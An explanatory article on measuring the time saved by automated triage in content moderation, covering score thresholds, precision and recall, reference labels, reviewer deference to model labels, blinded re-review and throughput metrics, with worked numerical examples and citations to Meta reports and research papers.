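# Measuring what automated triage saves in content review, and whether reviewers defer to the model's labels

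## How automated triage changes a review queue

Content review, or content moderation, means deciding whether posts, comments, videos and accounts break an online platform's rules. The largest platforms employ thousands of reviewers, who can look at very little of what users post. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's own figures for the second quarter of 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month. Platforms therefore use a triage model, which is a classifier or a language model that scores each case and routes it before any person sees it.

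Facebook's review system began without automated triage. Users reported posts, and staff worked through the reports in chronological order, as two of the company's managers, King and Gotimer (2020), recall in *How We Review Content*. By 2020, the company's models were removing some posts on their own and ranking others for staff to review.

A triage model can filter out cases so that no reviewer sees them, order the remaining cases, and advise reviewers, for instance by showing a label next to the post. Each of these can save time, but filters can miss violations, a poor order can delay their review, and reviewers can copy bad advice. A single figure for "time saved by AI" doesn't separate these effects.

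### One post from report to decision

Suppose a user reports a post that seems to threaten a shopkeeper. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook staff about a simulator of the company's review system, uses the term "job" for what this report creates. If a classifier flags the same post, that creates another job, and a second user's report the next day creates a third. According to VentureBeat, Facebook pools user reports with model flags and removes duplicates before sending anything to moderators. This matters when measuring savings because merging the three jobs avoids two reviews without any judgement about the content.

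The model then scores the post, and the platform compares the score with the thresholds that determine its route. If the score is very low, the model auto-dismisses the post, closing the case as harmless. If the score is very high, the model auto-actions the post, enforcing the rules against it. No person is involved in either decision. Posts that score in between go to human review.

Our threat falls in between, and automation sends it to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes this step for Facebook and Instagram. The threat then joins a queue of similar jobs and receives a priority. When a reviewer becomes free, the system gives them the job with the highest priority. The reviewer can clear the post, take action against it or pass the job to a colleague. The system can also pause a job and reopen it later, and Makhijani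 and colleagues give the example of videos that need checking at intervals.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

In a hypothetical example, 500 of a platform's 10,000 reported posts break the rules. The platform automatically dismisses posts that score below 0.02 and automatically acts on those that score above 0.95.

| Route | Violating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-dismissed | 30 | 5,970 | 6,000 |
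| Human review | 290 | 3,510 | 3,800 |
| Auto-actioned | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| All reported posts | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases that actually break the rules. Here it is 5% among all cases and 7.6% among those that reach reviewers, so triage has already changed the mix of cases they review.

Precision is the share of cases marked as violating that truly are. For the auto-actioned posts, it is 90% (180 of 200). Recall is the share of truly violating cases that the model marked as violating. Auto-action alone has a low recall of 36% (180 of 500). Lowering the upper threshold would normally raise recall and reduce precision somewhat.

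Platforms publish precision more readily than recall, the share of all violations that they catch. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced "enforcement precision", the percentage of removals that were correct, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. A company could reach such a figure while leaving most violations up.

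For judging a filter, the share of violations it wrongly dismisses is more informative than the share of its dismissals that are correct. In the table, 99.5% of dismissals are correct, but only 5% of posts are violations, so dismissing posts at random would be correct 95% of the time. The 30 wrongly dismissed posts are 6% of all the violations in the pile.

A threshold can be read as a probability only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten posts that score 0.9 are violations. If this model's scores were calibrated, at least 190 of the 200 posts auto-actioned for scoring above 0.95 would be violations. The table has 180, so the model is overconfident at the top of its range.

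This overconfidence can be partly corrected, but no single method works everywhere. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested several methods on guard models, which are language models that screen chatbot prompts and responses. For prompts, the most effective method was to estimate the model's bias from a nearly empty input and subtract it. For responses, simply rescaling the model's confidence helped more. A platform would benefit from checking calibration separately for each type of content and each policy.

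Where should the thresholds sit? *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats the choice as one of minimising cost, with the cost of a wrong decision on one side and the cost of a human review on the other. In its simplest form, a platform should dismiss a post without review only if

(probability that it violates) × (cost of missing a violation) < (cost of one review).

If a missed violation is as bad as having to do 50 extra reviews, the lower threshold is 1/50, or 0.02. If a wrongful removal is as bad as 20 extra reviews, the upper threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95.

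Lykouris and Weng find two faults with fixed thresholds. First, an average score doesn't show how much severity varies within a type of post. A type that is nearly always mild but occasionally terrible may need a reviewer more than one that is consistently borderline. Second, fixed thresholds don't account for how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng instead propose sending a post to review when the expected loss from trusting the model exceeds the estimated delay that one more case would add to the queue. The same post might then reach a reviewer on a quiet morning but not during an election, so an evaluator would need a record of the rule in force when the system routed each case.

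Both ways of setting the cut-off, at least in these simple forms, rely on a strong assumption about reviewers' accuracy. The inequality above treats human review as always correct, and Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers observe a post's true harm. Reviewers who follow the model's label would break that assumption.

### Filtering, and the cases it misses

Filtering offers the most obvious saving. In the table, it removes 62% of cases from the reviewers' queue. It probably saves a smaller share of their hours, since the posts a model can confidently close tend to be ones a person could clear in seconds.

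Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) provides the clearest current example. Meta wrote that it was now using large language models to take some posts out of reviewers' queues when it was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rule, and that this freed reviewers for content more likely to violate. The report does not give the number of cases closed this way, the level of confidence required or the share of closures that turned out to be wrong. It does include an error estimate for removals, one to two of every ten of which may have been mistakes in December 2024. This difference is understandable, since a user whose post is removed can appeal and expose the mistake, but when a report is wrongly dismissed there is no human decision to contradict the closure.

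Automatically dismissing a post also keeps the model from learning whether the dismissal was a mistake. People label only the posts that the model sends to review, so no one creates the labels that might correct a mistaken dismissal. Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling. If a new slang term for a threat scores 0.01, it will keep scoring 0.01 until someone deliberately reviews posts below the threshold.

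Some filters screen out a much larger share of traffic than the one in the table. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video system in which a smaller model, the router, screens out 97.5% of the traffic and a larger model ranks the rest. In online experiments on 12 types of issue, enforcement actions rose by 41% on average, and adding the larger model improved precision by 19%. Neither figure shows how many violating videos the router screened out.

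Human reviewers sometimes miss the same violations as an automated filter. Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* describes an Instagram post that spread Holocaust denial. Users reported it six times after it appeared in September 2020. In four instances, Meta's systems either judged the post harmless or closed the case automatically under a policy that the company had adopted early in the pandemic to lighten reviewers' workload. In the other two, human reviewers cleared it. An evaluator who blames automation for every case a filter misses is assuming, wrongly in this instance, that human reviewers would have caught it.

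### Ordering, and the cases it delays

Reviewing posts in a better order can bring harmful ones to a decision sooner, before trivial reports, but it does not make any single review shorter. Meta says it ranks content mainly by how severe the potential harm is, how quickly the content is spreading and how likely it is to violate the rules.

Nobody knows in advance how far a post will spread. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) models the cost of leaving a post in the queue as proportional to its views. A post may get nearly all its views in the first hour, or get few for a week and then spread quickly. For this reason, Facebook's system can reorder the queue as new information arrives.

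Any ranking rule also trades some delays against others. Makhijani and colleagues give a simple formula for a queue that contains urgent cases:

priority = (estimated probability of escalation) + α × (a term that grows with time in the queue).

When α is small, the cases most likely to need escalation are reviewed first, and ordinary ones may wait past their deadline. As α grows, fewer cases miss the deadline, but urgent ones wait longer. The average wait could stay about the same while the harm done during it changes considerably.

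If reviewers cannot reach the bottom of the queue, its order determines which reports get reviewed at all. In a bullying case before the Oversight Board, the body that hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, Meta explained that it automatically closes any report that no one has reviewed within 48 hours, as happened in this case. Meta removed the post for breaking its rules only after the Board had selected the case. A low priority was enough to leave the report unreviewed, without any model having to label the post harmless. A case record in the legal database CYRILLA describes a similar Meta queue for catching mistaken enforcement, in which a priority score sets the order and cases are reviewed only if capacity allows. A platform that counts expired cases as "resolved" will therefore overstate what its triage has achieved. Delays are easier to find than wrong dismissals because they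 leave timestamps.

### Advising, and the errors reviewers copy

By the time the Lisbon post reaches a reviewer, the screen may already show a good deal of advice. Meta says its reviewers' tools include a standard layout for each type of reported content, highlighting for slurs and dangerous organisations, and tooltips that explain certain words. Language models can add much more. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe et al., 2026), a survey by Google authors, describes models that summarise long comment threads and video transcripts, identify the relevant policy clause and draft an explanation for the decision.

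Automated triage could save considerable time for a reviewer who would otherwise have to read the transcript of an hour-long video. But if a summary leaves out the one threatening sentence, the reviewer has no reason to look for it, and a confident wrong label may mislead a reviewer who would have decided correctly alone. Kath and colleagues note that one such system was inconsistent in its final verdicts but good at defining key terms and finding the problematic passages. If this is true of other systems, it may be worth showing reviewers the passages without the verdict.

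Removing the label from the screen would still leave reviewers with some of the advice. Facebook's queues group jobs by suspected violation, so a reviewer who opens the hate-speech queue already knows that a user or the classifier flagged each job as possible hate speech. A job's position in the queue may also be a hint.

Lykouris and Weng observe that compliance with a model's advice is a general concern in research on human–AI decisions. Compliance is hard to monitor in a review queue because when a reviewer copies the model's error, the two agree in the records, just as they do when both are correct.

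### Why the measurement matters now

For years models handled the clear cases and people handled the rest, but that division is shifting. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI already did half of Meta's content review in June 2026, and *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes a similar move at TikTok. Meta says its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people do, while employees quoted by the Guardian spoke of "skeleton teams" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

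Meta uses its remaining reviewers' decisions to train its models. Before it lets a new system enforce rules, it also compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). AI has also begun to help measure the prevalence of violating content, which is the share of all content views that are views of violating posts, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Human judgement is thus becoming scarcer just as platforms rely on it to check the models, and it can only serve as a check if it is independent of the models.

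If the model mislabels 400 of the 3,800 posts in human review, and the reviewers see the labels and follow every one, the records will show perfect agreement. The 400 errors will enter the next training set as human decisions, and an auditor with only those records could not tell this model from one that made no errors.

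## Deciding what counts as a correct review decision

A platform needs reference labels, the decisions that an evaluator treats as correct, to measure how often its reviewers or its triage model are right. In cancer screening, a biopsy can show whether a suspicious mammogram really was cancer, but content review has no such independent test. Its reference labels are themselves review decisions, so they can be wrong, and they can be biased towards the model being tested.

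### Making a reference label

The simplest method is expert re-review, in which a policy specialist decides a sample of closed cases again. This requires one expert review per case, and experts are scarce. It also makes one person's judgment the standard. If the specialist reads the rule on threats more strictly than its drafters intended, reviewers who read it correctly will score badly. A specialist who opens a post a week later may also see replies that the first reviewer could not have seen.

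Alternatively, two reviewers can decide each case separately, and a third can decide the cases where they disagree. Suppose each reviewer errs on 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated. The first two will both be wrong on 1% of cases and will disagree on 18%. The third will settle a tenth of those disagreements wrongly, which adds errors on 1.8% of all cases. The final error rate is 2.8%, and each case takes an average of 2.18 reviews.

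Reviewers tend to make errors on the same cases. In *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020) observed that human mistakes at Facebook often correlate with task difficulty. If neither of the first two reviewers knows a slang term, they will agree on the wrong answer and the case will never reach the tiebreaker.

The same researchers built a system called CLARA, which estimates each reviewer's error rates from their decisions and requests another review only when confidence in the answer is too low. In use at Facebook, it saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting. CLARA can also treat a model's score as another review. That may be sensible for enforcement, but an evaluator who included the triage model's score in the reference label would be testing the model partly against itself.

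Seeded cases, which are cases with known answers placed in the live queue, work differently. Most of the cost comes at the start, when experts agree on the answers. After that, each seeded case takes up one review that closes no real report, so one seed in every 50 cases uses about 2% of reviewing capacity. In return, many reviewers decide the same case, which makes their scores comparable. (Seeding wrong model labels, to test deference, is a separate use of the method.)

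The answers to seeded cases become outdated when policies change. In March 2026, Meta announced a new definition of "Violence Inducing Entities" and said that it would remove QAnon and Antifa content when it appeared with signals of a threat. Experts would have to recheck any seeded case on those subjects. An evaluator should therefore store the policy version with every answer and score each decision under the rules in force when the reviewer made it.

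Reviewers may also recognise seeded cases from an old date, a dormant account or a post that a colleague has mentioned, and reviewers who know they are being tested will probably take more care than usual. Seeded cases drawn from recent live cases are harder to spot, but the platform has to replace them more often.

Successful appeals may look like free reference labels, but they cover only the decisions that users chose to contest.

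### Agreement when violations are rare

Once the evaluator has reference labels, the obvious score is accuracy, the share of decisions that match them. Accuracy can be badly misleading when violations are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts (2%) break the rules. A reviewer who approves everything without looking is 98% accurate. A careful reviewer who catches 160 of the violations and wrongly removes 240 harmless posts is only 97.2% accurate.

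| | Approves everything | Works carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 0 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Harmless posts removed | 0 of 9,800 | 240 of 9,800 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 97.2% |
| Precision | undefined | 40% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.52 |

The reviewer who does no work has the higher accuracy. Precision and recall show the difference between the two reviewers, because neither measure counts harmless posts that a reviewer leaves alone. The careful reviewer was right about 160 of the 400 posts marked as violating (precision) and caught 160 of the 200 violations (recall). Researchers often combine the two measures in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The careful reviewer's F1 score is 0.53.

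Cohen's kappa takes another route. It measures how far agreement exceeds the level that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The careful reviewer marks 4% of posts as violating, and 2% are violating according to the reference labels. If the reviewer's decisions were unrelated to the reference labels, both would be "violating" on 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.08% of posts and both would be "harmless" on 0.96 × 0.98 = 94.08%. Chance agreement is therefore 94.16%, and kappa is (0.972 − 0.9416) ÷ (1 − 0.9416), or 0.52. For the reviewer who approves everything, chance agreement is 98%, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is zero.

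Kappa has its own weakness, which is that it depends on the share of violations among the posts reviewed. If half the posts in the careful reviewer's pile were violations, and she still missed 20% of violations and removed about 2.4% of harmless posts, her kappa would rise to 0.78 and her precision to 97%, although she would be no better at her job. This matters because triage changes the mix of cases that reach reviewers, so a rise in kappa or precision after a platform introduces it may come from the new mix. Recall (also called sensitivity) and specificity, the share of harmless posts that the reviewer correctly clears, are safer to compare across piles, but even these will shift if triage leaves reviewers with harder cases.

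Measuring recall also takes a large sample when violations are rare. A random sample of 1,000 cases at a 2% base rate contains about 20 violations. If the reviewer caught 16 of them, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. The usual remedy is to sample likely violations more heavily and then weight each case to correct for the oversampling. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes this practice at Meta, where violation prevalence is often below 0.1% and a uniform sample would contain hardly any violations.

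### Keeping the second reviewer blind

These scores mean little if the person who supplies the reference label has seen the decision being tested. Suppose a reviewer and a re-reviewer are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. If the re-reviewer works blind, they will agree on 82% of cases. If the re-reviewer can see the first decision and simply accepts it half the time, agreement rises to 91%. The first reviewer's measured accuracy rises by nine points even though neither reviewer's decisions have improved.

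Breast screening provides evidence on how strong this effect is among professionals. Two readers examine each mammogram and an arbiter settles disagreements, much as in content review with a tiebreaker. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (*Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 2021) studied 1.1 million women screened in England, where some second readers could see the first reader's opinion and others saw only the word "Entered". At a woman's first screening, when the first reader wanted to call her back for tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the opinion was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, hiding the opinion made almost no difference.

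Each extra agreement in that five-percentage-point difference kept a case from the arbiter. The comparison was observational, however, and first readers also called back fewer women where the second readers were blind, even though first readers had no earlier opinion to see. Part of the difference in overall call-back rates therefore probably reflects differences between the screening centres.

An independent second opinion adds information but also false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers about 99,000 mammograms, the blind second reader called back 612 women whom the first reader had passed. Of these, 530 did not have cancer and 82 did, adding to the 616 cancers that single reading had found.

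A model's label can influence a reviewer much more than a colleague's opinion does. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to tag excerpts from community conversations, mainly about vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against tags from people who had worked unaided, but 0.79 when the same output was measured against tags from people who had seen its suggestions. Suggestions from a second model, Llama, produced a similar increase, from 0.44 to 0.79.

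The model's suggestions also changed what the workers found in the conversations. They found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data when they worked without help, and 19 when they could see GPT-4's suggestions. A platform that estimated its base rate from labels made this way could be wrong by a similar factor.

Expertise does not reliably prevent deference to a model's labels, though trained moderators might defer less than these crowdworkers did on a subjective task. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% when they worked alone to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

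The model's suggestions may have helped annotators find the right answer in some cases, but labels made with its help cannot show whether they did, because the labels would look the same whether the model had corrected the annotators or misled them. A platform that believes its model improves reference labels can test this by having experts decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the model's suggestions.

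Seeded cases with clear answers can show whether a worker is paying attention, but to detect a drift in judgement, an evaluator also needs difficult cases that still have a defensible answer. Schroeder and colleagues mixed check questions into the task, choosing ones where nearly everyone agreed on the answer. The failure rate on these questions was 11.6% overall and showed no significant change, even as the other labels moved sharply towards the model.

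Blinding in a review tool means hiding the model's label and score, the earlier decision, and any queue name that could reveal them. Blinding should be hard to undo. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that UK reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves, so a platform with a similar option would need to log its use.

### Meta's precision metric

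Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the best-known published measurement based on reference labels. Meta samples content it has acted on across Facebook and Instagram, has people label each item again as violating or not, and estimates precision from those labels. (Meta's worked example has "incorrectly" where the definition requires "correctly".) For the first half of 2026, Meta reported average precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake.

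Meta's method calls for a 95% interval around each estimate, although the summary of the 2026 report gives only the averages. For example, if a platform relabels 1,000 randomly chosen removals and finds 910 correct, the interval runs from about 89% to 93%. This range accounts for chance variation in which removals were sampled, but not for mistakes by the people relabelling them.

Meta acknowledges that such mistakes happen, though it thinks they typically don't affect the result. It says that two people may review a sample, with a third to break ties, and that the metric covers most, but not all, enforcement actions. In its account, Meta does not say whether the people relabelling posts can see the earlier decision. If their queue contains only removed posts, they could guess that decision every time, even with the label hidden. Mixing in posts that the platform left up would prevent this.

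A single average can also hide a poor result on a small but serious category. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company acts on hundreds of millions of spam items on Facebook each quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million spam items with 92% precision and 8 million items for violence with only 70%, overall precision would still be 91.4%. For this reason, Meta measures precision separately by type of harm when it estimates the number of wrongful removals. Averages over time have a similar problem. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled false positives during a very brief part of the fourth quarter of 2025, an increase that might barely show in a half-year figure.

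The larger limitation is still that precision doesn't count missed violations. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* made a related objection to Meta's figures for late 2025, arguing that a platform that removes far less content will naturally make fewer mistaken removals. A platform can also raise its precision by skipping the removals it is least sure of, even though some of them would have been correct.

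Meta's prevalence metric captures some of the missed violations that precision omits. Meta estimates it by having people label the content that appeared in a sample of views, so a missed post that nobody viewed doesn't affect the estimate. Prevalence also doesn't distinguish between posts that the triage model dismissed, posts that a reviewer wrongly cleared, and posts that waited too long in the queue. An evaluator of triage would need reference labels for posts from each of these groups.

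### Correcting for errors in the reference label

Errors in reference labels don't cancel out when one kind of case greatly outnumbers the other. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 200 violations, labellers with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would correctly mark 180 violations, but they would also wrongly mark 196 of the 9,800 harmless posts. The measured base rate would be 3.76%, nearly twice the true rate of 2%.

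If the evaluator knows the two error rates, she can work backwards with a formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.0376 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0176 ÷ 0.88 = 0.02, the correct 2%. The numerator subtracts the harmless posts that the labellers would mark by mistake, and the denominator adjusts for the violations they would miss.

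The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the evaluator assumed a specificity of 97% instead of 98%, the formula would return 0.9%, and at 96% it would return a negative number. Yet a test on 1,000 harmless posts would measure a specificity of 98% only to within about 0.9 percentage points either way. At low base rates, most of the testing effort should therefore go into measuring specificity.

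Most removed posts, by contrast, are violations, so relabellers mistakenly clear more posts than they mistakenly flag. Suppose relabelling gives a precision of 91%, and the relabellers have a sensitivity and specificity of 95% each. The corrected precision is (0.91 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.90, or about 96%. Mistakes by relabellers who can't see the earlier decision can therefore make a platform look less accurate than it is, while relabellers who follow that decision raise the measured precision.

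The formula also assumes that error rates measured on one set of cases hold for another. This assumption often fails, so the model that Nguyen and colleagues built at Meta lets each labeller's sensitivity and specificity vary with a classifier's score. They found that for one prolific labeller in a public set of film-review sentences, sensitivity rose with the score and specificity fell. Error rates measured on easy seeded cases would be too low for the borderline posts that fill a triaged queue. An evaluator can reduce this problem by estimating error rates separately within bands of the model's score.

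Reference errors also distort comparisons between models and people. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found label errors in 6% to 21% of the examples in existing datasets, and calculated that language models may perform up to 15% better than measured with the faulty labels. When a model was more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, it was right over two-thirds of the time. Rechecking the labels a model disagrees with is therefore a useful way to find mistakes, but rechecking only those labels can only raise the model's score. Evaluators also need to recheck a random sample of the cases where the model and the label agree, because both may be wrong.

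### When the measuring instrument moves

On a working platform, error rates change whenever managers retrain reviewers or redesign the tools, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in the fourth quarter of 2025. It attributed the increase to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples.

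This was Meta's third such explanation in a row. The company had given largely the same reason for increases in several categories in the third quarter. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed an earlier apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and stated that views of such content had not increased.

The arithmetic makes the explanation plausible. The fourth-quarter rise is 0.035 percentage points between the midpoints of the two ranges. Reviewers could produce it by marking 35 more of every 100,000 harmless views as violating. They could also produce it by catching about 92% of violating views instead of 60%, which would make the new figure more accurate. But a real increase in nudity could produce the same rise, and the published ranges are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

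One way to tell whether the labelling or the content has changed is to keep a sample from the earlier quarter and have the retrained reviewers relabel it blind. If the sample's prevalence rises from 0.065% to about 0.10%, the labelling has changed, and if it stays at 0.065%, the content has changed. Publishing that result with the new figure would let outsiders check the explanation.

Statistical models of reviewer error may not remove the need for such a test. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reported that its estimates of violation rates were robust to changes in reviewer quality. But a method that learns largely from disagreement among reviewers will have difficulty detecting when training shifts all their decisions in the same direction.

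The same caution applies when a figure improves. Meta reported that nudity prevalence on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credited language models for closing gaps in enforcement. But in March it had said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. Some of the fall may therefore come from the change in measurement, unless Meta labelled samples from both periods the same way.

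### Cases on which experts disagree

Some posts may not have a single correct answer. For example, "someone should burn that shop down" could be a threat or a customer's angry joke. Two trained specialists can reasonably disagree under the same policy, and a tiebreaker then produces a label without removing the doubt about which answer is correct.

Measured agreement can depend heavily on the rule for combining votes. When Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's suggestions with the tags of unaided workers, the overlap was 40% if three of the five workers had to agree on a tag, 24% if four had to, and 8% if all five had to. Evaluators need to fix the rule in advance, because choosing it after seeing the results would let them pick which of these figures to report.

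Keeping each expert's vote also helps. Suppose five experts label 1,000 cases blind, agreeing unanimously on 900 and splitting three to two on the other 100. A reviewer matches the majority on 890 of the unanimous cases and 60 of the split ones, for an accuracy of 95%. Forty of the reviewer's 50 apparent errors are on split cases, where two experts gave the same label as the reviewer. An expert picked at random would also match the majority on 60% of the split cases, so by this measure the reviewer does as well on them as the experts do. The ten errors on unanimous cases are the ones worth investigating.

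Handling time may help identify disputed posts before a panel sees them. In Davidson's *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (2026), 1,854 people compared pairs of invented social media posts and chose which was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. They took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur and they had to weigh other details. The participants were not professional moderators, and they compared two posts rather than judging one. Individual response times were also noisy, so a slow decision is better treated as a reason to ask for more blind labels than as proof that a post is disputed.

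Evaluators should report results separately for cases that split the experts, rather than drop them. Dropping them would raise everyone's score and exclude the posts where a model's label might sway the reviewer. If experts keep disagreeing about the same kind of post, the policy may be unclear. Its drafters can then clarify the rule, and the experts will have to relabel the affected cases.

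## Measuring throughput, waiting time and workload

Reference labels show whether review decisions are right, but not how much work the decisions take or how long posts wait for them. Workload and waiting time need separate measures, and triage can improve some of these while making others look worse.

### Seven measures and how to game them

Suppose someone posts the threat against the shopkeeper at 9:00 and a user reports it at 15:00. It enters a review queue at 15:05, and a reviewer opens it at 17:05 and removes it 90 seconds later. The handling time is 90 seconds. Turnaround time, which Makhijani and colleagues count from when a job enters the queue, is about two hours. Response time, counted from the report, is five minutes longer. Time to action, counted from the original post, is just over eight hours.

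The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Metrics for Content Moderation* uses these definitions of response time and time to action, but warns that platforms often give different measures the same name. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*, for example, defines a turnaround time for reports from selected outside organisations. It starts when Meta receives the case, so it would exclude the six hours the threat was online before anyone reported it.

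| Measure | Question it answers | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per hour | How quickly do reviewers close cases? | Pick short cases and skip long ones |
| Handling time | How much work does one case take? | Decide before reading or watching everything |
| Reviewer hours per 1,000 incoming cases | How much human work does the whole intake require? | Pad the intake with trivial flags, or leave out audits and appeals |
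| Backlog | How many cases are waiting? | Let old cases expire |
| Age of the oldest case | Are reviewers leaving any case behind? | Close and reopen a case to restart its clock |
| Time to action | How long does a post stay up before a decision? | Start the clock at the report, or average only the closed cases |
| Views before action | How often did people see a violating post before the platform acted? | Leave out violating posts that the platform never acted on |

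Reviewer hours per 1,000 incoming cases is the best single measure of what triage saves, because it includes the cases that no person sees. But the platform decides what counts as an incoming case. If it lowers the threshold at which a classifier flags posts, and the triage model dismisses the extra flags, the figure falls even though reviewers work as long as before. An evaluator should therefore keep the definition of an incoming case fixed and also report total hours.

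Averages of waiting time often leave out the cases that are still waiting. If 90 of 100 cases close within an hour and the other ten are still open after a week, the mean for closed cases is under an hour. Platforms also commonly track the share of cases that miss a target time. Leaving a late case open for another week does not change that share, but the age of the oldest open case keeps rising.

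Makhijani and colleagues measure handling time as the time a job is on the reviewer's screen minus periods of inactivity, which they can detect roughly from a lack of mouse or keyboard activity. This method may understate the work in the longest cases, because a reviewer who watches a long video without using either would look idle.

When reviewers can choose their cases, their choices affect every measure of speed. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators, who can take reports in any order. Just over half of those who used the review queue went straight through it for at least part of their work. Some took the newest reports first because the activity was still live, and others took the oldest first because that seemed fairer. A few cleared the obvious cases before the difficult ones. One moderator's queue rarely held more than 150 items,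 and they could usually clear it in under ten minutes, or about four seconds an item.

If reviewers reasonably clear easy cases first and the shift ends early, decisions per hour can look high even though the hard cases remain. Facebook's system limits this choice by assigning the next job, although Makhijani and colleagues mention that jobs can also be skipped or transferred. An evaluator would therefore need a log of skips and transfers as well as decisions.

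The number of views a post gets before action is taken comes closest to measuring harm, but it can mislead. TSPA points out that catching a post before it reaches a wide audience may look less impressive than catching it afterwards, because fewer views are recorded. Views are also a poor guide to harm for offences such as human trafficking, where offenders avoid attention.

### When triage removes the easy cases

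For example, a platform might receive 10,000 cases a day and use a triage model that settles 80% of the clearly harmless cases and 80% of the clear violations.

| Type of case | Time per case | Cases without triage | Hours | Cases with triage | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmless | 20 s | 6,000 | 33.3 | 1,200 | 6.7 |
| Plain violation | 30 s | 2,500 | 20.8 | 500 | 4.2 |
| Hard | 90 s | 1,500 | 37.5 | 1,500 | 37.5 |
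| All | | 10,000 | 91.7 | 3,200 | 48.3 |

The model closes 68% of the cases but saves only 47% of the hours. Multiplying the 6,800 closed cases by the old average of 33 seconds gives a saving of 62 hours a day, but the actual saving is 43 hours.

Every reviewer works at exactly the same pace as before on each type of case, but the mix of cases has changed. As a result, mean handling time rises from 33 to 54 seconds and decisions per hour fall from 109 to 66, which makes the reviewers seem much slower.

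If a manager kept the old target of 109 decisions an hour, reviewers would have to finish all 3,200 cases in 29 hours. If the easy cases still took their usual time, reviewers would have 44 seconds for each hard case instead of 90. The fastest way to meet such a target is to accept whatever label the model shows, so the target itself could cause the deference that an evaluator is trying to detect.

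A fairer target would compare the hours a mix of cases should take with the hours it took. In the example, the remaining cases should take 48.3 hours at the old speeds. If reviewers spent 52 hours on them, they would be working at 93% of their former pace. TSPA notes that platforms mostly use averages for groups of broadly similar reviews, which serves the same purpose. The platform should define the groups by features it knows before review, such as language, format and suspected violation. Otherwise, reviewers could improve their scores by relabelling easy cases as hard.

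Breast screening offers real figures for a similar change in case mix. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an AI system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the rest. Removing the tagged examinations would cut total reading time by about 43% but raise the mean time per examination from about 51 to 67 seconds. Easier images may not explain the whole gap, because radiologists may also read faster when they see a "normal" tag.

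The example above probably overstates the saving, because it assumes that the harmless posts left in the queue take 20 seconds each, like the ones the model dismissed, and a model tends to leave behind the posts that look ambiguous. If the remaining harmless posts took 30 seconds and the remaining plain violations 45, the saving would fall from 47% to 41%.

### The work that triage adds

Some of the saved hours go back into checking the model and handling appeals and repeat reports. Suppose that each day two people each blindly review the same 200 cases that the model settled, at a minute per review. That takes 6.7 hours. Suppose also that automated removals lead to 100 more appeals a day than human removals did, and that users re-report 100 wrongly dismissed posts a day. At two minutes each, these take another 6.7 hours. The net saving falls from 47% to 33%, or 30 hours a day.

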